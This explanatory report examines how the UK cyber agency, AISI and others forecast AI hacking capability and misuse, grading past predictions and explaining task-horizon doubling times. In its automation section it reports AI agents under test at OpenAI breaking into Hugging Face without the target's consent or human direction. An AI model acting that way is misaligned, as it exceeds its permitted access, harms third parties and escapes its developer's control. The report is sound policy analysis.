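# How far ahead governments and AI labs forecast AI capabilities and misuse

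## Capabilities, misuse and how far ahead to look

Governments and AI companies try to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and what harm people will do with them. Governments use these forecasts to write laws and to direct police, intelligence and cyber-security work, while companies use them to decide which safeguards a new model needs before release. The systems are mostly general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same document often covers both capabilities and misuse, because a model that helps programmers find faults in their own code can also help criminals find faults in other people's.

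A forecast horizon is how far into the future a judgement reaches. A company checking whether a customer is writing ransomware this week has a horizon of days, while a ministry planning a new regulator may have one of fifteen years. The two need different evidence, and a good answer for one may be useless to the other.

### What models can do and what people do with them

A capability forecast predicts what AI models will be able to do, for example that by the end of next year some model will be able to break into a typical company network without human help. Once such a model exists, its developer can test the claim in a laboratory. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, and a misuse forecast predicts how many people will try this, whom they will target and how successful they will be. These outcomes depend on more than the model's capability, because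 someone must also have access to the model, want to do the harm and get past the victim's defences.

Developers largely control access to their models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to counter misuse mainly by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. This involves guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could copy), training the model to refuse, and controlling its use. A company's forecast of how its own model will be misused is therefore partly a forecast of what the company itself will do.

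Intent is harder to forecast than capabilities. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that individuals' decisions were one of the two main obstacles to predicting wars and coups, because intentions can be impulsive or opportunistic and are hard to deduce even from good classified intelligence. There is little reason to think a lone extremist or a small criminal gang is easier to predict than a head of state.

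Defences change too, sometimes because of the same technology. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving cyber defenders access to powerful new capabilities before others, and says threat analyses should cover the cost and feasibility of misuse as well as attackers' motives.

The same AI capability can raise or lower the number of successful attacks, depending on how many attackers adopt it and how defenders use it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases its estimates on factors including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the probability that the steps of an attack succeed. Suppose that 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year and 1% of attempts succeed, which gives 100 successful attacks. If a new model doubles its users' success rate and every group adopts it, the total rises to 200. If only a tenth of the groups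 adopt it, the total rises to 110. If defenders then use the model to halve every group's success rate, the total falls from 110 to 55, which is lower than before the model existed.

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, illustrates the gap between capability and misuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that language models looked ideal for phishing because they cut costs, need little skill and write fluently. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away domain names. Writing the emails probably never held attackers back. Some scammers may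 prefer clumsy emails, since only the most gullible people answer them.

That evidence stops in 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed that adoption might be gradual. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now describes misuse incidents as numerous and growing rapidly, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. So the phishing case is better evidence of a delay between capability and misuse than of lasting immunity. For catastrophic harms, the same study finds little real-world exposure, and the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessment. Forecasters of AI-assisted biological attacks therefore have to start with what models can do and reason through all the steps above to what people might do, whereas forecasters of fraud can count actual cases.

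The length of the delay is uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. Language models drafted this RAND study, and its human authors reviewed it. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

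### Two meanings of "time horizon"

The literature uses "time horizon" for two unrelated quantities, occasionally in the same document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) uses it for experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive (a forecast horizon) and, one page later, for the periods over which AI systems pursue a goal.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, uses "horizon" in a further, technical sense. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives it from the results of models and people on the same tasks, mostly in software. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them. A model with a two-hour task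 horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It cannot do everything that a person does in two hours, because task horizons differ enormously between kinds of work.

A single prediction can include both a forecast horizon and a task horizon. For example, "Within two years, models will complete month-long software projects half the time" has a forecast horizon of two years and a task horizon of one month.

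### Three distances and their decisions

Tactical analysis has the shortest time horizon. It covers current or imminent events and informs decisions made within days or months. A typical example is a company deciding whether to close the account of a customer who keeps asking its model for help with what looks like malicious software. The evidence is a record of the customer's recent behaviour, so the company doesn't need to forecast years ahead.

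For forecasts that reach from the next model to about two years ahead, the typical decision is whether to strengthen safeguards before a release. Many developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual commitment, in which a developer adds security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers took such steps because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, although their tests had not shown that it had. Evidence from tests also starts to become scarce at roughly two years. A lead researcher on task horizons, writing for METR (2026), says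 that test builders mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one to two years.

Passing laws and building institutions requires looking five to twenty years ahead. A parliament can sometimes pass a statute much faster, but the statute then stays in force for a long time, and a new agency needs staff, money and working routines before it is useful. Sarma and colleagues give the example of unemployment insurance and retraining for workers whom AI displaces. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out, but setting up the payment system takes years of legislative and administrative work. Such decisions depend on strategic analysis, which covers longer-term developments and measures in law, investment or preparation that take years to have effect.

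### Four methods

Monitoring tracks an early-warning indicator, something observable now whose change should signal a later capability or harm. It requires observing the same thing repeatedly and, ideally, setting in advance a level at which somebody must act. It produces an alert rather than a predicted date. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussions wanted governments to watch for increased bioweapons activity as AI improves. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long-range assumptions once AI systems complete multiweek software projects alone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) calls this approach "monitor-and-adapt" and lists Dutch flood protection among its precedents. It says the advantage is being able to settle who acts and how without predicting when. The danger is that an indicator changes too late, since some of the harm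 may be under way by the time bioweapons activity is visible.

Extending a measured trend requires a series of comparable measurements and the assumption that growth will continue in the same way. It gives the level expected on a given date, or the date when a given level is expected. If a task horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Over 24 months, a 10-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours (about one working month) if it doubled every six months, and to 640 hours (about four working months) if it doubled every four. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, and Sarma and colleagues note signs of acceleration since. The method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and small differences in the assumed growth rate produce large differences in the forecast over a decade.

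Structured expert judgement means asking a chosen group precisely worded questions and combining their answers by a set procedure. In a Delphi study, experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts. Structured expert judgement produces a ranking, a probability or a range of dates, and shows how much the experts disagree. The wording of the questions greatly affects the answers. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

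Scenarios describe possible futures, usually without probabilities, and are used to test plans. Building one requires a plan to test and a few important uncertainties, such as whether progress stalls or speeds up. The exercise produces a list of places where the plan fails. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for advanced AI in the same way. A scenario can show that a ministry would have nobody to call in an emergency, but not whether the emergency will come in 2028, in 2040 or at all.

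### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Balakrishnan and colleagues see the purpose of warning as giving policymakers time to respond. A warning can therefore support a complete response only if its lead time is longer than the response takes.

Lead time is shorter than the forecast horizon when analysts need time to write and officials need time to be convinced. A 24-month forecast that takes four months to reach a minister leaves her 20 months to act, or 14 if she waits another six for confirmation.

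Suppose a law against some AI-assisted crime takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement, and forecasters expect AI to be capable of assisting that crime in 12 months. If drafting begins today, the law will take effect 12 months too late. Lawmakers needed the warning a year ago to have the law in force on time. A more precise forecast now, such as one that specifies month 12 rather than month 11, would not bring the law into force any sooner.

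The warning is still useful. The government can ask developers to hold back the release or restrict access for a year, or it can use a quicker measure, such as early access for defenders, until the law takes effect. The law may also only need to be in place before serious misuse begins, which can be later than when the capability appears. If criminals need another 15 months to get hold of the model and learn to use it, serious misuse begins in month 27, three months after the law takes effect. This is one practical reason to forecast capabilities and misuse separately.

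The remaining remedy is to do the slow work in advance. If officials finish 20 months of drafting and consultation before an indicator moves, only four months of work remain, and a 12-month warning is ample. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards against the misuse of extremely advanced AI can take years to establish, so they would come too late if preparation began only after the capability had arrived. Developers face the same timing problem on a smaller scale when they set a test threshold low enough to leave time for new safeguards.

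People may still be protected when there is too little lead time to prepare a response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important capability changes with the time an adequate response takes, and adds that even when capabilities change faster than that, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning given when no harmful event would have followed, and a miss is a harmful event that came without a warning. In account monitoring, a legitimate security researcher may lose their account because of a false alarm, while a miss lets a fraudster continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that enforcement can hinder useful safety research and that some misuse is difficult to detect.

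With a given method of detection, catching more malicious users tends to mean flagging more innocent ones, because their behaviour overlaps. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a program gives each account a suspicion score. At a low cut-off, the company catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 1% of honest customers, about 10,000 people. If it raises the cut-off until it flags only 0.1% of honest customers, about 1,000 people, it catches 60. Even at the stricter setting, most flagged customers are innocent, because there are so many more honest customers than malicious ones. To catch more malicious users while flagging fewer innocent ones, the company needs better information, such as a human review of each flagged account.

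Longer-range forecasts involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the errors are harder to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A common argument is that misses are so much worse that governments should accept many false alarms. Sarma and colleagues reply that unnecessary rules also do real harm, for example by giving large incumbents an advantage and preventing some research from ever starting, and that this harm is easy to overlook because it is spread out and hard to measure. They add that the argument, if pushed far enough, would justify almost any precaution. Their objection seems right, but it applies much more strongly to restrictive laws than to testing laboratories or trained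 staff, which keep some value even if the feared capability comes late.

Companies also get more feedback than legislatures. A company that closes accounts can review thousands of decisions and adjust its cut-off within weeks, while a legislature may get one chance in a decade to pass a law. If that law deters the misuse, the warning that prompted it can later look like a false alarm.

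## The UK cyber agency's two-year assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on defending its computer systems. It published two forecasts, in January 2024 and May 2025, of how AI would change hacking over roughly the following two years. It gave most of its claims a standard probability term and many of them a date, so outsiders can check much of both forecasts against what happened.

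For both assessments, the agency combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second one, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The published versions give judgements and short explanations but do not show which evidence supports which judgement, so outsiders can check whether a forecast came true but not whether the agency had good reasons for making it.

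### The assessment of January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared on 24 January 2024 and looked two years ahead. Its main claim was that AI would help different attackers with different parts of their work. The agency rated this help as uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The four ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

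| Part of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
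| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The agency expected that writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) and moving through a network would continue to depend on human experts, so any limited gain would go mostly to attackers already skilled at these tasks. It expected novices to gain most from better deception, since a language model removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. The agency thought attackers were unlikely to achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025.

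The agency based all of this on the assumption that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur within the two years. It advised keeping the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could have large effects on malicious software and on exploits for unknown flaws. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British government analysts, asks them to separate judgements based on information from those based on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption is wrong. The NCSC stated its assumption openly but gave no forecast of what would happen if AI improved unusually fast.

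### The assessment of May 2025

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025, about eight months before the period covered by its first forecast ended. The agency said the new assessment built on the old one, but it did not grade the old judgements. The scope also changed. The second assessment covers intrusion (breaking into computer systems) but leaves out influence operations (attempts to sway what people believe). It also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, which the agency had excluded in 2024.

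The phrase "to 2027" could mean a forecast horizon of 20 months, if the period ends at the start of 2027, or 32 months, if it ends at the close of that year. The agency dropped its no-breakthrough assumption. Instead, it wrote that AI and its use in cyber operations were changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely."

### The probability yardstick

"Likely" has a fixed meaning in that sentence. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale that British intelligence analysts use:

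| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | More than 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to less than 50% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to less than 100% |

PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The scale also requires analysts to indicate how probable they think something is, rather than write that it "might" happen and leave the reader to guess.

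Some of the terms are still easy to misread. "Realistic possibility" means a chance only slightly worse than even, though it can sound dismissive. "Unlikely" is more seriously misleading. If an agency calls ten events "unlikely" and its forecasts are well judged, it should expect about three of them to happen.

PHIA has analysts rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. Confidence describes how sound and stable the basis for an estimate is, including how quickly the situation is changing. An analyst could call an event unlikely with low confidence to warn readers that new information might easily change the estimate. The NCSC's two published assessments give probabilities without confidence ratings, which is a pity in a field that changes so quickly. The remark about technical surprise only partly makes up for this, because it applies to the whole document and doesn't identify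 the shakiest judgements.

### What the agency expected by 2027

In May 2025 the agency was almost certain that AI would keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, which would make cyber threats more frequent and intense. It thought this was highly likely to come from improvements to existing techniques rather than new kinds of attack.

The agency judged it highly likely that the biggest development would be the use of AI to find software flaws and write exploits for them. In 2024, it had expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people.

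When a software company discloses a flaw and issues a fix, attackers try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. By 2025 the time between disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the agency was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. Users cannot protect themselves by updating against a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet. The agency thought it highly likely that AI would improve the discovery and use of zero-days, but only by skilled groups able to adapt AI models or build their own. If defences lagged behind or stayed the same, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

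The agency also thought it highly likely that AI tools would let a wider range of states and private groups break into systems, and that skilled criminals would get round the safeguards on available models and sell the result as a service. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it concluded that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace and a large number that did not.

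The agency also judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027". It said skilled people would still need to be involved, and expected them to automate parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or changing malicious software quickly enough to avoid detection.

### How the judgements have held up

Much of the public evidence on how the NCSC's forecasts turned out comes from the agency's own annual review of November 2026, which covers the twelve months to the end of August. The agency sees only the attacks that victims report or that its own systems and partners detect.

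The expectation that attackers would improve old methods instead of inventing new ones has held up well. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the review by the technology trade association techUK, none of the AI use that the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. TechUK's *NCSC Annual Review* adds that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak credentials or deception.

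The forecast about known flaws also looks right in direction. The review describes attackers increasingly using AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, and in June 2026 American officials shortened their deadlines for dealing with serious flaws because of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts after the discovery of a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. That figure measures the agency's response and gives little indication of how much AI had sped up the attackers.

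The forecast of more frequent and more intense attacks was one of the agency's most confident, but its own caseload does not support it. Parliament's research office, POST, cites 429 incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review, of which the agency classed 204 as nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 337 incidents that needed the agency's support the following year, 80 of them nationally significant. From these figures, nationally significant incidents appear to have fallen by about 60%.

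Attacks did not necessarily become rarer. In April 2026, more than halfway through the second of those years, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described the number of incidents as "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. That is hard to reconcile with a 60% fall unless the agency changed how it classifies incidents or the number dropped suddenly. The judgement was also about the effect of AI, and the caseload can't show whether there would have been even fewer attacks without it. Still, there should be clearer evidence by now for a forecast that was "almost certain". In November 2026 Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", so he apparently thought the worst was still to come.

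There is some evidence that access has spread. Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The agency had expected this of most groups other than the most capable. It had expected only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise to use AI to its full potential, but the Russian example suggests that even a major state may prefer the cheaper approach.

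Predicting a divide between defenders was safe, because organisations' security was already so unequal. The NCSC repeated the prediction in 2026, while a government pilot called Project DROMOS used advanced AI to find hundreds of potential flaws in government code. Few small firms could run a similar project themselves.

The judgement about critical systems is nearly impossible to grade because it gave a probability just under even and applied only if defences lagged. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture in which Horne said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, with about three quarters believed to involve states. These figures do not separate the attacks that AI made possible from those that would have happened anyway.

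The January 2024 assessment's forecast that attackers would refine existing methods has held up equally well. Its forecast about deception is harder to test because the phishing figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite end too early to cover most of the two-year period.

### Grading the automation judgement

The NCSC did not define a fully automated advanced attack, so a grader has to decide what would refute the forecast. The attack must be advanced, which rules out a program that scans the internet for one known flaw and infects whatever it finds. The target must be a real system whose owner is trying to defend it. A person may start the software but may not direct the attack after that, whether by choosing the next step or by repairing a failed exploit.

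Laboratory results do not meet this test. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, mentions rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios by AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. But even if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on AISI's simulated networks, that would not show whether it could do the same to a company whose staff were fighting back.

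The case that the forecast failed rests on an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was a real target and had not agreed to take part. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, so its staff could hardly have been directing them. The attack came 14 months after the NCSC published its assessment, well inside the forecast period on either reading of "to 2027".

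Defenders of the forecast can answer that the NCSC was writing about threat actors, meaning the states, criminals and activists who attack on purpose. No public evidence up to late 2026 shows any of them carrying out an advanced attack without human direction. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The Hugging Face agents also ran inside a leading AI company, with resources that few criminals have. It is also debatable whether the break-in was "advanced", because the agency never defined the word.

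A further defence is that by "unlikely" the agency meant a chance of about 25% to 35%, and events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. If a rival forecaster had put the chance at 80%, the rival would have rated the event about 2.7 times (80/30) as probable as the NCSC did. That would be a reason to trust the rival somewhat more next time, but one event wouldn't prove either forecaster foolish. This defence does not cover the agency's statement that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", which had no probability attached.

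The judgement has probably failed as a forecast of what AI systems would be able to do, because agents showed they could break into a defended company without a skilled person guiding them. It still stands as a forecast of what hostile groups would do, though the period it covers has up to a year left. The wording supports both readings, since "development" and "need" concern what is possible, while the rest of the assessment concerns people who mean harm.

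In both assessments, the agency assumed that a person or a state was behind every attack, and it gave no estimate for attacks that nobody ordered. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by November 2026 the British government had committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the NCSC had joined a much more urgent warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber-security agencies issued a statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which Horne signed for the UK. They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline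 is not years, it is months."

The warning came just after the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

The statement covers a period of months, while the NCSC's assessments cover about two years. It gives no probabilities, and its central prediction uses the word "anticipated", which is not on the British yardstick. The prediction is also vague, because the agencies did not say what the industry's expectations were, so nobody can establish later whether the models exceeded them. The May 2025 judgement on automation is ambiguous too, but readers can at least check whether what it describes has happened.

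A more precise forecast might have added little for the intended readers, who were company boards and executives. The agencies asked them to:

- limit unnecessary access to their systems and connections to the outside
- install security fixes faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten control over who can reach critical systems
- test their plans for responding to an attack

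The agencies also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. They say the five actions are not new. A board should take them whether advanced attacks arrive in three months or three years, and directors are more likely to take in a short, simple statement than a page of probability terms.

Raphael Satter of Reuters described the statement as "light on details" and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice. The criticism is fair, because a board that already knows it should replace its old systems needs to know how much to spend and what to postpone, and a timeline of "months" gives it little help with either. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes two executives who agree with the statement, but both work for security companies, which have products to sell.

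A warning of months is also too short for some defensive work. A company can install a fix within days and rehearse its response to an attack within weeks, but replacing the old control systems of a power station or a water company usually takes years. The agencies noted that operational systems have long update cycles. In May 2025 the NCSC had already identified the less secure of these systems as a weak point. An operator that started work then would have been 13 months ahead of one that waited for the Five Eyes warning.

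The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the signatories, took a far more specific step the same month. Citing AI, it cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, as Satter also reported. This was a response to the race between fixes and exploits that the NCSC had described a year earlier. The decision required only a belief that attackers now move within days, not a forecast of how capable models would be in 2028.

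The agencies warned in the statement that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. If so, a two-year assessment may be out of date long before its period ends, and the NCSC would do better to revise its judgements several times a year. It has instead published new assessments at intervals of about 15 and 18 months.

### The assessment of November 2026

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out with the annual review on 3 November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. Despite June's talk of months, the agency kept to a horizon of about two years. It again drew on classified intelligence, industry, academic work and open sources.

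The best-known prediction from that day concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agency judged it highly likely that by 2028 a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. "Highly likely" on the yardstick means a chance of about 80% to 90%. In the headline, this became something Britain "must expect". techUK's summary of the same review said such malware would "likely" be used, which on the yardstick means only 55% to 75%. The yardstick helps only readers who see the agency's original wording, and most people learn of these judgements from summaries.

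This prediction should be easier to grade than the one about automation, because it specifies a type of attack, a type of victim and a country. But the phrase "AI-powered" could still make grading difficult, because it covers both ordinary malware that criminals write with AI and malware that queries a model while it runs, which are very different developments.

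## The UK AI Security Institute's measured trends

The NCSC expresses its forecasts in words such as "highly likely". Another part of the British government, the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how fast AI models are getting better at hacking. It reports this as a doubling time, the number of months it takes the task horizon of the best models to double. AISI opened in November 2023 and tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, some before their public release. It works with the NCSC, which turns the findings into advice for businesses.

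### From task times to a doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which came out in mid-May 2026, explains the method. The institute keeps a set of hacking exercises, each in a small, self-contained system with a weakness that the model has to find and exploit. Some exercises test attacks on websites. Others test reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. AISI gets from these exercises to a doubling time in five steps:

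1. It assigns each exercise a human time. Experts worked through more than a third of the exercises against the clock, and for the rest AISI relies on experts' estimates.
2. It has each model attempt the exercises several times. An attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
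4. It reads off the length of task at which the curve passes 80%, which is the model's task horizon.
5. It plots the horizons of the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve, whose growth rate gives the doubling time.

AISI took the general method from METR, which uses a logistic curve for step 3. In its simplest form, the chance of success at a task of length L is 1 / (1 + (L/H50)^b). H50 is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H50 × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. But if b stays the same from one model to the next, the choice of success rate affects how long the horizons are, not how fast they double.

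Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this figure applies only to tasks similar to those in its set, which covers only some of the skills a real attack requires.

### Eight months, then 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. It first published the figure on 18 December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the report, the 50% horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so horizons may have been doubling faster. In February 2026, its new estimate was 4.7 months.

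The two estimates cover different periods and rest on different data, so they don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The chart in the Trends Report begins in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate leaves out the slower early years. It counts only from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AISI also used only experts' estimates of the human times in the December chart, but by May it had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks.

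A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, shows how much the starting date affects the estimated doubling time. Lyptus used METR's method on 291 offensive cyber tasks, with ten security professionals as the human comparison. The firm calculated 9.8 months when it counted from 2019 and 5.7 months when it counted from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

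AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results, which cover software work more broadly. It found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's own figure of about seven months covers 2019 to 2025.

| Estimate | Tasks | Counted from | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
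| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results | Software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The recent estimates all lie between four and six months. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three groups of results depend on the same method and on many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect them all.

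AISI tested whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is small for a trend with so few data points, but this test cannot detect problems with the tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and few of those six have measured human times.

If the experts had overestimated the human time for every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. If they had overestimated only the longest tasks, the doubling time would be too short, because only the newest models can solve those tasks and only their horizons would be inflated.

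### An extrapolation that failed within months

AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But extrapolating it shows how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date.

Growth from 16 minutes to 8 hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings (t/d in the earlier formula, H × 2^(t/d)). With a doubling time of eight months, this takes about 39 months, so counting from the release of Sonnet 4.5, models would have reached eight hours around the end of 2028. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it takes about 23 months, which moves the date to the end of August 2027.

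Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By mid-May AISI had reported that the model solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, under the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap. Even on the faster trend, which AISI had calculated only in February, this level of performance would have come more than 15 months later.

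The comparison exaggerates the miss somewhat. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, and if it wasn't, 16 minutes was too low a starting point. A perfect score on six tasks is also too small a sample to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours, though it is good evidence of a large improvement. A model that could solve 80% of all the eight-hour tasks AISI might have chosen would solve all of a random six about 26% of the time (0.8^6), and one that could solve only 60% would still do so about 5% of the time.

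AISI's later work supports a lower figure. *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, puts the best models' horizon at roughly two hours under the 2.5-million-token cap. A model can solve every long task and still get a shorter horizon if it fails some short ones, because the curve is fitted to all the tasks. Growth from 16 minutes to two hours is 2.9 doublings, which would have taken about 14 months at the February rate. It took about seven, so the horizon was still growing at about twice that rate.

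AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. This was partly because its test tasks were too short. To estimate a model's horizon, the institute needs tasks that the model fails because they are too long, but its longest task takes a person 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, the data fit a horizon of 15 hours about as well as one of 50.

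### What the token cap hides

AISI imposes the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon for them. But the cap makes the results understate what models can do when allowed to work longer.

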